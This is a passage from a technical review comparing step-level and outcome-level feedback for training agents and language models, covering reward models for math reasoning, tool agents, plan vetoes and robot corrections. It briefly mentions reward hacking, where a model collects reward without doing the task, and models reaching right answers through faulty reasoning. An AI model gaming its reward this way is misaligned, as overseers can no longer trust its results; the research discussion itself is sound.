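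To learn from the marks, the team adapted the Bradley–Terry formula. A network estimates a utility U(t), which measures how well things stand at time t, given everything that has happened so far. A positive mark between times t₁ and t₂ means that the person prefers the later time, and the model gives this preference the probability

1 / (1 + exp(U(t₁) − U(t₂))).

A negative mark means the opposite. If there are both positive and negative marks between two times, the algorithm ignores that pair.

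Exact timing therefore matters less than it does for a mark on a single step. If a person clicks two seconds after the agent drops the roll, every comparison between a time before the drop and a time after the click is still correct. The Interactive Agents Team also tried a model that predicted where people would place their marks, but it did worse in early experiments.

The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility, U(t + 1) − U(t). Over an episode, these changes add up to the difference between the final and initial utility. So an agent that keeps picking up the roll and dropping it gains nothing if the utility returns to the same level each time. This avoids the loops that can arise when an agent treats every piece of praise as a reward.

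In the lunch-box run, a negative mark when the cup tips would lower the utility at about move 44. Reinforcement learning would still have to trace that drop back to the grip, as it does with RLIF's penalty.

The team started with an agent that had learned by imitating people, then trained it further with both imitation and reinforcement learning from the marks. When people instructed the new agent live, it succeeded about 92% as often as humans in the same role, and more often than an agent trained only by imitation. On a test of putting one object next to another, further imitation had stopped helping, but reinforcement learning roughly doubled the success rate.

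These results show that people can supply useful marks on a very large scale, even for tasks with no obvious score. But the team compared the new agent with imitation, and didn't train another agent on ratings of whole episodes or comparisons of short clips. We therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from the unit of feedback and how much from adding reinforcement learning.

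## Grading a language model's steps or only its answer

Language models that reason in text make it easier to isolate the effect of the unit of feedback. The model writes a solution step by step and ends with an answer, so researchers can grade either every step or only the answer of the same solution. Both ways of grading can use plain marks of right or wrong, so the content of the feedback doesn't have to differ.

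Suppose each of 5 pupils gets 2 lunch boxes, each box holds 2 yoghurt cups, and the model has to work out the number of cups. It writes:

1. Add the boxes and the cups: each pupil gets 2 + 2 = 4 cups.
2. Multiply by the number of pupils: 5 × 4 = 20.
3. The answer is 20.

The answer is right only because 2 + 2 happens to equal 2 × 2. Outcome supervision passes the whole solution, so training makes all three steps more likely, including the addition. Process supervision marks step 1 wrong.

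If each box held 3 cups, the same method would give 25 instead of 30. Outcome supervision would mark this solution wrong, which would also penalize the correct multiplication in step 2. Over many problems with different numbers, the model can still learn that adding is the mistake, because adding usually leads to a wrong answer. Outcome supervision therefore discourages bad reasoning only to the extent that it produces wrong answers on the training problems.

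### The first comparisons

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) tested both kinds of supervision on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems with whole-number answers. In the outcome condition, a model started from five worked examples, generated 96 solutions to each problem and trained on those that reached the right answer. In the process condition, it learned to copy human-written solutions.

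The researchers measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained at least one wrong step. At test time, each model generated 96 solutions per problem, and the researchers selected one by majority vote or with a reward model. An outcome reward model learns to predict whether the final answer will be right, and a process reward model learns to predict whether the steps so far are right.

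| Training | How the solution was selected | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Training on final answers led to almost as many right answers as training on steps, with only one to four tokens of human-supplied text per problem instead of hundreds. But it led to more faulty reasoning. In one solution, the model wrote that there are "2 days in a day" and still got the right answer.

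The first two rows differ in the kind of feedback as well as its unit, because they again compare a corrective demonstration (a written solution) with an evaluative rating (a check of the answer). The last two rows are closer to a fair test because only the reward model changes. The difference there is small, 4.4% against 3.5%, and could easily be noise because people disagreed about many of the wrong steps. The process reward model had also received both kinds of supervision, since it started from the trained outcome reward model and then learned from 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first major mistake.

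The outcome reward model learned something about steps. Its scores agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the final-answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for such a model than calculating the answer. When they used its scores to train the model that had started from five examples, the share of right answers with a wrong step fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

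### Harder problems and 800,000 labels

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) used a stronger model, GPT-4, and much harder problems from the MATH dataset of competition questions. People labelled the steps in each solution as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first negative one. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

A process reward model trained on these labels scored each solution by multiplying its steps' probabilities of being correct. For example, ten steps with a probability of 0.99 each give a score of about 0.90, but changing one of them to 0.2 lowers it to about 0.18. The highest-scoring of many solutions to each problem had the right answer 78.2% of the time. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process reward model's top-scoring solution was right 72.9% of the time,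 compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting.

The two reward models were trained on different data. The outcome reward model's dataset was about ten times larger and contained randomly sampled solutions. For the process reward model, the researchers mostly selected convincing solutions with wrong answers, so that labellers would spend their time on mistakes the current reward model missed. Checking only the final answer also meant that some solutions with bad reasoning were marked as correct.

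Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large process reward model took the place of the human labellers. They trained small reward models on identical sets of solutions with three kinds of label:

- a mark for each step up to the first mistake
- one mark for the solution, based on whether the large model found a mistake anywhere
- one mark for the solution, based only on the final answer.

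Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size, and the final-answer check gave the worst. The first two conditions differ only in whether the label shows where the mistake is, so the gap between them is good evidence that a finer unit helps. Selecting convincing wrong solutions made step labels about 2.6 times as data-efficient.

This seems to conflict with the near tie Uesato and colleagues found. Lightman and colleagues suggest that the amount of supervision explains the conflict, because in their results a little process supervision performed about as well as a lot of outcome supervision. The difficulty of the problems probably matters too. If nearly all solutions contain an error, the learner gains very little from being told that another one is wrong, but it still benefits from being told where the error is.

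Neither the large nor the small experiment trained the generator, the model that writes the solutions. The reward models only chose among finished solutions, so the results don't show that training with step rewards improves the generator. A reward model that ranks ordinary solutions well could still give high scores to strange ones that the generator learns to produce during training.

The labelling was also demanding. To qualify, labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 solutions. At first, they judged several alternatives for each step and could write their own if all were bad, but they spent a lot of time supervising long, uninteresting solutions. The researchers then had them label complete solutions up to the first mistake. Without an answer key, a labeller has to look for the first mistake anyway to judge whether a solution is right, so marking its position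 adds little work.

### Step labels from sampled continuations

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the labellers with a second language model, the completer. To label a step, the completer starts from the solution so far and writes N different endings (N = 8 in the paper), and a program checks their answers. A hard label marks the step as good if at least one ending is right. A soft label is the share of endings that are right.

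These labels need only the answer key, so they contain no more human information than outcome supervision does. The additional information about steps comes from computation. Labeling every step of a ten-step solution takes 80 endings. Jia and colleagues describe such methods as mimicking process supervision with outcome data. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces the work by using a binary search to find the first wrong step, which takes at most four checks instead of ten.

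Math-Shepherd improved both selection and training. The language model Mistral-7B solved 28.6% of MATH problems before reinforcement learning, 31.3% after training with an outcome reward model and 33.0% after training with a reward for each step. On GSM8K, the figures were 77.9%, 81.8% and 84.1%. These results fill the gap that Lightman and colleagues left, although step rewards beat outcome rewards by only about two percentage points.

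#### When a wrong step gets a good label

Suppose the lunch boxes hold 3 cups each, and the solution begins, "Add the boxes and the cups: each pupil gets 2 + 3 = 5 cups." The completer writes eight endings. In six, it multiplies 5 by 5 and answers 25. In the other two, it writes that boxes and cups can't be added, calculates 2 × 3 = 6 and reaches the right answer, 30. The soft label is 2/8, or 0.25, but the hard label is "correct".

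With 2 cups per box, the wrong step would score even higher, because the completer could continue without correcting it and all eight endings would give the right answer, 20.

Correct steps can also get bad labels if the completer is too weak to finish the problem. If it succeeds from a correct step only 10% of the time, the chance that all eight endings fail and the step is labeled wrong is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. With 32 endings, this falls to 3%. But if the completer also recovers from a particular wrong step 10% of the time, increasing the endings from eight to 32 raises the chance of labeling that step correct from 57% to 97%.

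### How much noise, and what reduces it

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared hard labels from seven completers with human labels in PRM800K. The completers' labels were right for 61% to 67% of steps, and the largest completer was no better than the smallest. By Guo's rough correction for random errors, a label that is wrong 35% of the time is worth 9% of a perfect one. However, these errors aren't random, because they depend on what is easy or hard for the completer.

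Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained process reward models on labels from three sources. They tested the models on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones, and it is low if either is low. They also had each reward model pick the best of eight solutions.

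| Source of step labels | Labelled solutions | ProcessBench score | Right answers when picking from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled endings | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were the best for finding errors, despite being far fewer, but the ranking reversed when the task was to pick a right answer. That task does not penalise a reward model for tolerating bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. None of the three picked right answers more often than a majority vote, which was right 66.2% of the time. Tests based on picking answers, including most of those by Lightman and colleagues and in *Math-Shepherd*, are therefore weak evidence of whether a reward model can recognise faulty steps.

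Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which sampled endings and the judge agreed on where the first error was. This removed about 60% of the data, but the resulting reward model found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

#### Correcting for the completer's ability

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, found that completers tended to place the first mistake too early on problems they rarely solved, because they failed even after correct steps. Strong completers often placed it too late on problems they usually solved, because they could correct the mistake.

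Their method avoids problems the completer rarely solves, and it samples endings only for solutions with wrong answers. If the completer usually solves a problem, the method treats every step of a solution with the right answer as correct. Steps near the estimated first mistake get soft labels, calculated by dividing the completer's success rate after the step by its success rate on the whole problem, up to a maximum of 1. If a completer solves a problem in 50% of its attempts and succeeds in 40% of attempts after a certain step, that step gets 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The division adjusts for low success rates that are mostly due to the completer's difficulty with the problem rather than to the step.

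These changes raised the ProcessBench score from 19.9 to 59.1 with labels from a small completer of 1.5 billion parameters. Labelling took only 6% of the usual computation. A dataset of 101,000 solutions performed about as well as PRM800K, and adding labels from two other completers improved it.

#### Removing recoveries

Xie and colleagues handle recoveries by having a language model check whether each successful ending explicitly corrects the step in question. If it does, the ending counts as a failure. In the lunch-box example, both successful endings correct the addition, so the step would get a label of 0. But the check would miss the case with 2 cups per box, where nothing gets corrected.

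This raised the accuracy of the labels to between 67% and 71%, depending on the models. Xie and colleagues then trained a reward model on the cleaned labels, replaced any label that differed strongly from the model's score, and trained it again. The reward model's ProcessBench score rose from 30.4 with the original labels to 44.3 with the cleaned ones and 57.4 after retraining. A reward model can correct labels this way only if most of them are already right, since otherwise it would reinforce its own mistakes.

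The same difficulty arises with problems that combine text and images. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, examined a dataset of 565,000 solutions in which a step counts as correct if any of 16 continuations from it reaches the right answer. This rule labeled fewer than 4% of the steps wrong. Steps with only one or two successful continuations affected training much like wrong steps mislabeled as correct. The researchers selected a tenth of the dataset, choosing solutions that contained both right and wrong steps and whose "correct" steps usually led to the right answer. This tenth trained a reward model as well as the whole dataset did.

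### Rewarding progress

Sampled endings measure how likely the completer is to succeed from a given point. In reinforcement learning, this is the completer's value Q(s, a), which isn't the same as the correctness of the step. It may also be the wrong reward for training. Jia and colleagues prove that an agent that maximises another policy's Q values can end up far from the best policy, even if the values are exact. Advantages, Q(s, a) − V(s), avoid this problem. They measure how much a step changes the chance of success, and maximising any policy's advantages leads to the same best policy as maximising the true reward.

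For example, suppose a problem can be solved with algebra or by trial and error, in two steps either way. The completer starts with each method half the time. It finishes the algebra correctly only 10% of the time, but a better model could always do so. Trial and error gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever model finishes it. The completer's chance of success before the first step is therefore (0.1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.45.

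| Method | Chance after step 1 | Chance after step 2 | Sum of chances | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, finished correctly | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | −0.35 + 0.90 = 0.55 |
| Trial and error | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.35 + 0 = 0.35 |

Rewarding a model with the chances themselves would favour trial and error, although algebra always works if the model can finish it. The advantages favour algebra because the intermediate values cancel when they are added up, leaving the final chance of success minus the starting value, which is 0.45 for both methods. The Interactive Agents Team's rewards for changes in utility add up in the same way, and both kinds of reward give an agent no net reward for returning to where it started.

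Math-Shepherd rewards each step for its potential to lead to the right answer, which is much closer to a Q value than to an advantage, and it still improved accuracy. So the problem Jia and colleagues identified can occur but doesn't always. The proof for advantages allows for estimation errors, but the possible loss grows with those errors and with the number of steps.

The theorem doesn't determine which policy's advantages are easiest to learn from. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) recommends using those of a separate "prover" policy, because ordinary reinforcement learning already estimates the training model's own advantages and adding them again would contribute little. A prover can be too strong or too weak to help, since one that succeeds from almost anywhere, or almost nowhere, gives every step an advantage near zero. In a small artificial task, a model trained with a suitable prover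 went from mediocre performance to 100% accuracy in 350 rounds.

Advantages also improve the label in the lunch-box problem with 3 cups per box. If the completer succeeds 90% of the time from the start and 25% of the time after the wrong addition, that step gets 0.25 − 0.90 = −0.65, although its hard label was "correct". With 2 cups per box, the wrong addition raises the success rate from 90% to 100%, so it gets +0.10. An exact measure of progress towards the right answer can therefore still reward bad reasoning. If the reasoning matters, someone or something has to judge it separately from the answer.

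### The turn to outcome rewards

In 2025, developers had great success with models trained directly on outcomes. Jia and colleagues cite the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as an example. The experiments above suggest several reasons why a laboratory might train this way.

A program can check a final answer or run a test on code with very little computation, so a laboratory can grade millions of attempts without labellers or a reward model. Sampled step labels take much more computation to produce and are often wrong. Training against a learned reward model also reinforces any outputs that exploit its errors, and the reward model may need new data as the language model changes. A check of the final answer can be incomplete, but changes in the language model's writing style don't make it less accurate.

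Grading each step can also penalise useful behaviour. A model that tries an approach, finds a mistake and corrects it may solve problems that it could not solve in one clean attempt. If a solution's score is the product of its step scores, the abandoned approach lowers the score even though the model recovered. Outcome rewards leave the model free to explore. Jia and colleagues also proved that, when recorded data has good coverage, learning without step rewards need not require exponentially more data.

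Outcome rewards work poorly when success is rare. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts and the algorithm learns by comparing 16 attempts. All 16 will fail about 85% of the time, which leaves no difference in reward to learn from. Xie and colleagues also say that outcome rewards suffer from inefficient exploration and reward hacking, in which a model gets the reward without doing the task properly.

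Some methods combine step and answer grading. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), learned reward models can supplement sparse outcome checks with partial credit or feedback on steps. One method it describes, PRIME, derives step rewards from outcome labels and keeps updating its reward model on the language model's latest solutions. Since PRIME needs no separate step labels, a system can reward the learner for every step even when people supervise only outcomes.

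### Agents that use tools

*ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) tested step feedback on agents that answer questions with tools such as web search, a calculator and a programming language. Its 485 questions require several dependent tool calls. People labelled the agent's steps and rewrote the wrong ones, and the agent continued from the corrected step, much as a robot might after a brief human takeover.

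To train the reward models, the researchers used a language model to label and correct another set of runs. Each reward model then chose the best of 30 attempts at each ToolComp question. With attempts from an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model, the process reward model's choices were right 42.7% of the time, compared with 23.9% for the outcome reward model. After the researchers fine-tuned the agent on corrected runs, the figures were about 60% and 49%.

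Each step consisted of a thought, the choice of a tool and the input for that tool. Nath and colleagues compared one mark for the whole step with separate marks for its parts, and they also varied whether the reward model could see the tool's output:

| Unit | With the tool's output | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole step | 60.3% | 55.4% |
| Parts of a step | 49.5% | 45.7% |

The finer unit did about ten points worse. Nath and colleagues suggest that labels for the parts were too noisy or too restrictive. It may also be hard to judge a search query without seeing its results. So the smallest unit isn't necessarily the best, even when a machine produces the labels at little cost.

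How the researchers combined the step scores mattered much more. When they ranked runs by their highest-scoring step, 60.3% of the choices were right. With the lowest score, the average or the product, only 23% to 26% were right, well below the outcome reward model's figure. The lowest score and the average penalised runs that went wrong and then recovered, and the product favoured short runs. The highest-scoring step tended to come late in the run, when it is easier to see whether the agent has succeeded.

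The process reward model may therefore owe some of its success to judging outcomes. Zhang and colleagues noticed something similar in mathematics, where many process reward models gave their lowest score to the final answer. Like Lightman and colleagues, Nath and colleagues didn't use the reward models to train an agent, so their result has the same limit.

### Longer tasks and unclear steps

For a short problem with a reliable answer key, it is hard to do better than outcome rewards if only the answer matters. Step feedback is more useful when people will read the reasoning. Uesato and colleagues point out that in a maths lesson, a wrong explanation that reaches the right answer is harder to filter out than a wrong answer.

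Step feedback should help more as tasks get longer, because success gets rarer and each outcome covers more steps. But sampled labels also take more work to produce. With eight endings for each step of a 100-step run, labelling that one run would take about 40,000 further steps. If the agent has changed files or sent an email, the designer also has to restore everything it changed, whereas on a maths problem the completer can start from a copy of the text. Progress marks at a few points, like the checks Emadi analyses, would reduce both the sampling and the restoring, and each mark would cover a result that is easier to judge than a single click.

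Some tasks have no obvious steps to grade. Uesato and colleagues give the example of designing a computer chip's layout. A program can measure a finished chip's area and power use, but only an expert could judge whether a single placement decision was good, and a strange-looking decision might prove useful. Outcome feedback suits this task because the measurements cover most of what the designer wants.

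In medicine or law, the result may be hard to check and the steps hard to separate. A diagnosis can depend on how several findings fit together, so an expert might accept each sentence and still reject the argument. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) regard it as an open question whether models trained on step labels in mathematics can find errors in such fields. Their five datasets, which cover medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, pair long solutions with experts' notes on what is wrong. Researchers can use these notes to test whether a reward model rejects an argument because of its flaw or for some other reason.

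## Vetoing plans and correcting subgoals

An overseer who vetoes a plan judges a whole run before it starts. If the overseer rejects the lunch-box plan because the fruit would rest on an open yoghurt, the robot never sees the mess it would have made and has to learn from the overseer's answer alone.

### What the learner can infer from a veto

The four subgoals can come in 4! = 24 orders. Suppose only one of them is acceptable and the robot has no idea which. A bare veto rules out the proposed order and leaves the other 23:

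| Answer to the plan | Orders left | Information |
|---|---|---|
| "No." | 23 | 0.06 bits |
| "No, the fruit has to go in before the cup." | 12 | 1 bit |
| "Sandwich first, but then the fruit." | 2 | 3.6 bits |
| "Sandwich, fruit, cup, lid." | 1 | 4.6 bits |

After a bare "No", the robot can't tell which subgoal was wrong, or even whether the order was the problem. The overseer might have wanted a spoon in the box. A language model could guess the reason from general knowledge, but it might guess wrong and learn the wrong lesson.

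A complete replacement fully specifies this plan, but the robot may not be able to use it for anything else. A reason such as "Don't put anything on an open yoghurt" allows more packing orders, but it applies to every box with a yoghurt in it.

*Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025) trained a language model on feedback from an automatic checker, which either reported only whether a plan was valid or explained why an action failed. Llama-3 produced more correct plans when trained on explanations. Its share of correct plans was 5 percentage points higher than with verdicts alone in a block-stacking puzzle, 7 points higher in a delivery task, and 15 points higher in a version of the block puzzle with disguised names. A person's explanations would probably be less reliable than the checker's.

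Approval can be more informative than a veto. In the example with 24 orders, one approval would identify the right order immediately. People may also approve plans that their own instructions exclude. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a traveller who asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8 but would accept a lower rating if the meals were much cheaper. The traveller may not realise this until a cheap restaurant comes up, so asking about preferences in advance doesn't help much.

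Zhang and colleagues tested this with a simulated user whose hidden preferences determined which trips were acceptable. The agent got a limited number of answers from the user and then revised the conditions a trip had to meet. Its score combined the share of acceptable trips that the conditions allowed with the share of allowed trips that were acceptable. For the same number of answers, the agent scored 9.7 points higher (out of 100) when it showed the user trips outside the original conditions than when it asked about preferences. With a different language model, the gain was 11.2 points. These gains are large, since the best agent in the main comparison scored only 14.

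In a study with 20 people, a majority agreed with the simulated user in 11 of 12 scenarios, and the group split evenly in the other. The agent learned what one user would accept on one trip, but its own policy stayed the same.

### What a plan leaves out

An overseer can veto a plan only for problems that the plan reveals, and the lunch-box plan doesn't mention grips. A plan that specified all 100 moves might reveal the rim grip, but it would take much longer to read, and the robot can't choose a precise grip before it sees where the cup is. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), a study of people correcting teams of language-model agents, reports that the agents' plans were often at the wrong level of detail.

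The overseer can instead veto single actions, which show exactly what the agent is about to do. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this in *Trial without Error* with agents learning three Atari games. The overseer watched every frame and replaced any catastrophic action with a safe one before it took effect, and the agent received a penalty. After about 4.5 hours, the Blocker, a neural network trained on the overseer's decisions, took over.

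The researchers defined a catastrophe in Pong as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders as shooting one's own barriers. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games, and the agents still learned to play well. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was dying on the first level, the Blocker reduced deaths from 0.005 per frame without oversight to 0.0001, but did not eliminate them. With an earlier Blocker, the rate had been 0.002. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in its 20,000 training labels, and after retraining the rate was 20 times lower.

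Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time as

time per decision × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training.

For Pong, the overseer needed 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per catastrophe × 120 catastrophes, or about 4.4 hours. This time rises as the agent improves, because the overseer has to watch more safe behaviour for each catastrophe. If only one observation in 100,000 were catastrophic, collecting the same 120 examples would take about 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every ledge it could fall from, the paper's estimate is at least a year.

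In all three games, the agent could avoid the catastrophe by changing course at the last moment. The lunch-box robot can't do this once the cup is tipping, so the overseer would have to block the rim grip at move 38, before anything looks wrong.

### Checking subgoals before labelling moves

An overseer can combine the two levels by correcting subgoals first and looking at single moves only where necessary. Le, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, call this hierarchical guidance. Their agent has one policy that chooses subgoals and a separate policy for carrying out each subgoal. After some initial demonstrations, training repeats these steps:

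1. The agent runs the whole task.
2. The overseer checks the final result. If it is good, no more feedback is necessary.
3. If the run failed, the overseer gives the right subgoal at each point where the agent chose one.
4. The overseer goes through the subgoals in order and stops at the first problem. If the agent chose the wrong subgoal, the label from step 3 is enough. If it chose the right one but didn't achieve it, the overseer gives the right action for each move in that subgoal.
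5. The algorithm retrains the policies on all the labels so far.

In the lunch-box run, the sandwich passes the check and the cup fails. The overseer labels moves 26 to 50 and ignores the fruit and the lid, because labels for moves made beside a tipped cup would teach the robot little about packing fruit in a tidy box. This feedback comes after the run, so unlike a veto, it can't prevent the failure.

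#### The cost ratio

DAgger would require 100 labels for the failed run. Hierarchical guidance requires labels for 4 subgoals and at most 25 moves. With H_HI subgoals per run and H_LO moves per subgoal, the cost of learning compared with DAgger is roughly

(H_HI + H_LO) / (H_HI · H_LO).

For the lunch box, the ratio is (4 + 25)/(4 · 25) = 0.29. The formula leaves out constants. If checking a subgoal takes as much effort as labelling one move, the four checks raise the ratio to 0.33. The best split of 100 moves is ten subgoals of ten moves each, with a ratio of 0.20. With 50 subgoals of two moves each, the ratio would be 0.52 because the overseer would have to label so many subgoals.

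The saving applies to the whole of training. In the proof, the learner starts with a set of candidate policies, follows the majority and discards every candidate that a label contradicts. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the candidates, so a learner with 1,024 candidates makes at most 10 mistakes. Suppose the robot has 1,024 ways of choosing subgoals and about a million (2²⁰) ways of carrying out each of the four subgoals. It can fail at most 10 + 4 × 20 = 90 times. Labelling every move of those runs would take 90 × 100 = 9,000 labels. Hierarchical guidance would take at most 90 × 8 = 720 subgoal labels and checks, plus 80 × 25 = 2,000 move labels, or about 30% as much work. Both methods also require a check of the final result after every run.

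The overseer saves time only if subgoals are quick to check. Le and colleagues assume that the overseer can judge a subgoal by its final state, for example by seeing whether a robot has reached the lift. If checking each subgoal took as long as labelling its 25 moves, the failed lunch-box run could take 4 + 100 + 25 = 129 units, which is more than DAgger's 100. The overseer would probably also need a picture of the box after each subgoal, since the lid hides everything at the end. This comparison does not address how accurately people check finished work.

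The method also assumes that a run succeeds if the agent chooses every subgoal correctly and each one passes its check. But a cup could be standing in the box when the overseer checks it and fall over when the lid closes. The run could then fail even though every subgoal passed, and the overseer would have nothing to correct.

#### Mazes and Montezuma's Revenge

Le and colleagues tested the method on mazes of 16 rooms with lava to avoid. The subgoals were to enter a neighbouring room or go to the target, and each took about five moves. Hierarchically guided DAgger reached a success rate of nearly 100% in fewer than 1,000 episodes, and it did better than ordinary DAgger while using only a fraction of the move labels. It needed most of these labels early in training. Once the agent could carry out the subgoals, the overseer mainly corrected its choice of room. The researchers counted each labelled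 step and each check as one unit of effort, so the experiment didn't measure how long people would take.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the overseer supplied only subgoals, and the agent learned the moves by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each subgoal it achieved. The first room requires more than 200 moves and has four subgoals: reach the stairs, get the key, return, and open the door. The agent stored experience for a subgoal only if the overseer agreed with its choices up to that point. A comparable method without an overseer chose bad subgoals and filled its memory with useless experience. Even when the researchers cut the task to two subgoals, this method mostly failed to learn the second.

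An overseer who can't play the game could supply these subgoals. But someone also had to write programs to detect when the agent achieved each one, and the reinforcement learning gave very different results from run to run.

### Correcting a robot by speaking to it

*Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used spoken corrections to retrain a two-armed robot. Every four seconds, the robot's high-level policy uses camera images to choose an instruction in words, such as "pick up the sponge". Its low-level policy turns the instruction into arm movements. When a person says "move a bit to the left", those words temporarily replace the high-level policy's instruction.

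The system stores each correction with the images from that moment and the two seconds before it. It then trains the high-level policy to give the same instruction in similar situations, much as HG-DAgger learns from takeovers. The low-level policy doesn't change, because the correction contains no arm movements to copy.

The researchers tested the robot 20 times per condition on each of three tasks. These are the gains in success rate over the original policy, in percentage points, across the stages of each task:

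| Task | With live corrections | Alone, after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Packing three objects in a bag | 25 to 50 | 20 to 45 |
| Making a bag of trail mix | 30 to 45 | 15 to 20 |
| Cleaning a plate | 15 to 25 | 15 to 25 |

The researchers had included small adjustments in the robot's original training data, but its high-level policy rarely selected them until it was retrained on people's corrections. Retraining therefore mainly taught the robot when to use skills it already had.

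#### Plan errors and skill errors

*Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (Zha, Cui et al., 2023) presents DROC, a system that first determines whether a correction concerns the robot's plan or a skill used to carry it out. For example, a one-armed robot has to put scissors in a closed drawer and starts by picking them up. The user says, "You should open the drawer first." A language model classifies this as a plan error, makes a new plan and stores the lesson that the robot can hold only one thing at a time. The robot then misses the drawer handle, and the user tells it to move right. The model classifies this as a skill error, rewrites the code for the movement and stores the gripper's corrected position.

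For a new task, DROC looks for lessons from similar tasks and compares images of the objects. The images help because a drawer with a knob needs a different grip from one with a horizontal handle, even though the instruction is the same. The language model's weights never change, so all the learning is in the stored text, code and numbers.

The researchers compared DROC with a version that stored complete corrected plans instead of lessons. They taught both versions one task and then counted the corrections they needed on a related one:

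| What the user's correction was about | DROC | Storing complete plans |
|---|---|---|
| Personal preferences | 0.5 | 1 |
| What the robot can physically do | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Common sense | 0 | 1.5 |
| The state of the scene | 0.5 | 1.5 |

This supports the idea that a reason carries over to other tasks better than a replacement plan does, but the test covered only seven pairs of tasks, with three trials of each. In separate tests of skill corrections, DROC needed fewer than half as many corrections in the first round as an earlier system that treated each correction as a new instruction. Three of the researchers acted as the users in those tests.

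#### Skills the robot doesn't have

Neither system can learn a missing skill from a high-level correction. Telling the lunch-box robot to "grip it lower down" can fix the mistake at move 38 only if the robot has already learned to grip cups round the body. It can then learn to give itself that instruction. DROC can adjust where the robot grips or how far it pulls, but only with the movement functions its programmers provided.

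Shi and colleagues found evidence of this limit. A person giving live corrections is close to an ideal high-level policy, but the robot still often failed with those corrections, and its success rate was not much higher than after retraining. They conclude that further improvement has to come from the low-level policy. Hierarchical guidance avoids the problem because the overseer can also label the moves.

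### Editing a plan can help or harm the task

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied whether people's involvement improves a language-model assistant's results. It divided 248 participants into four groups. One could edit the assistant's plans, one could correct its actions during execution, one could do both, and one could do neither. Everyone worked on the same six simulated tasks, three with flawed plans and three with good ones.

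| What participants could correct | Average success | Currency exchange (flawed plan) | Alarms (good plan) | Trip (good plan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 0% | 95% | 6% |
| Execution | 53% | 0% | 89% | 23% |
| Plan | 47% | 10% | 75% | 3% |
| Plan and execution | 56% | 13% | 82% | 22% |

The average differences were not significant, but each kind of involvement mattered on particular tasks. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the assistant could perform only one action per step. Some participants noticed and split the step. The trip plan was good, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and only participants who supervised the execution could correct it.

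Editing often made good plans worse. Their average ratings fell from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8, and success on the alarm task fell significantly. Participants deleted steps 394 times, more often than they added or split them, and some deletions may have removed details that the assistant needed. A veto without edits can't damage a good plan this way, but a needless veto forces the agent to replace the plan.

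People also have to notice a problem before they can veto a plan. For each flawed plan, only 3% to 21% of the participants who couldn't edit recognised that it would not lead to the right result. He and colleagues suggest that the plans' clear structure made them look convincing. Involvement in planning also increased participants' mental effort and frustration, and lowered their confidence in the plans.

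Of 717 tasks with a top-rated plan, 235 still failed, nearly always because the assistant used the wrong details in an action or couldn't produce a valid one. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is much weaker than current models, so today's assistants would probably fail less often.

Other studies of planning with people measured how those people experienced it. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), 24 people used a spreadsheet assistant with and without a planning stage. Planning changed how they exchanged information with the assistant and improved their view of the collaboration. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent that can't act until the user accepts its plan. Its designers hypothesize that this early effort will save work later.

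### Training on accepted, rejected and edited plans

None of these studies of assistants tested whether the agent made better plans the next time, so an overseer who fixes every plan might still have to repeat the same corrections.

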